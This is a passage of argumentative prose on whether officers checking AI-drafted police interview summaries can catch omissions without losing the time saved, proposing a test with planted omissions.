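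This reply is right about some tasks, but it doesn't answer a good part of the objection. People can assess a draft quickly and still miss its errors, and in most of the experiments they missed many. An officer who checks every statement in a summary also won't discover that the AI left out a threat the witness mentioned. Someone would have to read or listen to the whole interview to find that, which is most of the work the summary was meant to save. The success of AI in breast screening doesn't answer Relins and Birks either, because they think people can oversee systems built for a single task, as that one was.

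Whether oversight cancels the savings therefore depends on the task, and a police force could test this before relying on the AI. It could time officers writing summaries by hand and checking AI drafts, plant omissions in some of the drafts, and count how many the officers find. If officers find most of the omissions only when checking takes about as long as writing a summary by hand, Relins and Birks are right about that task.
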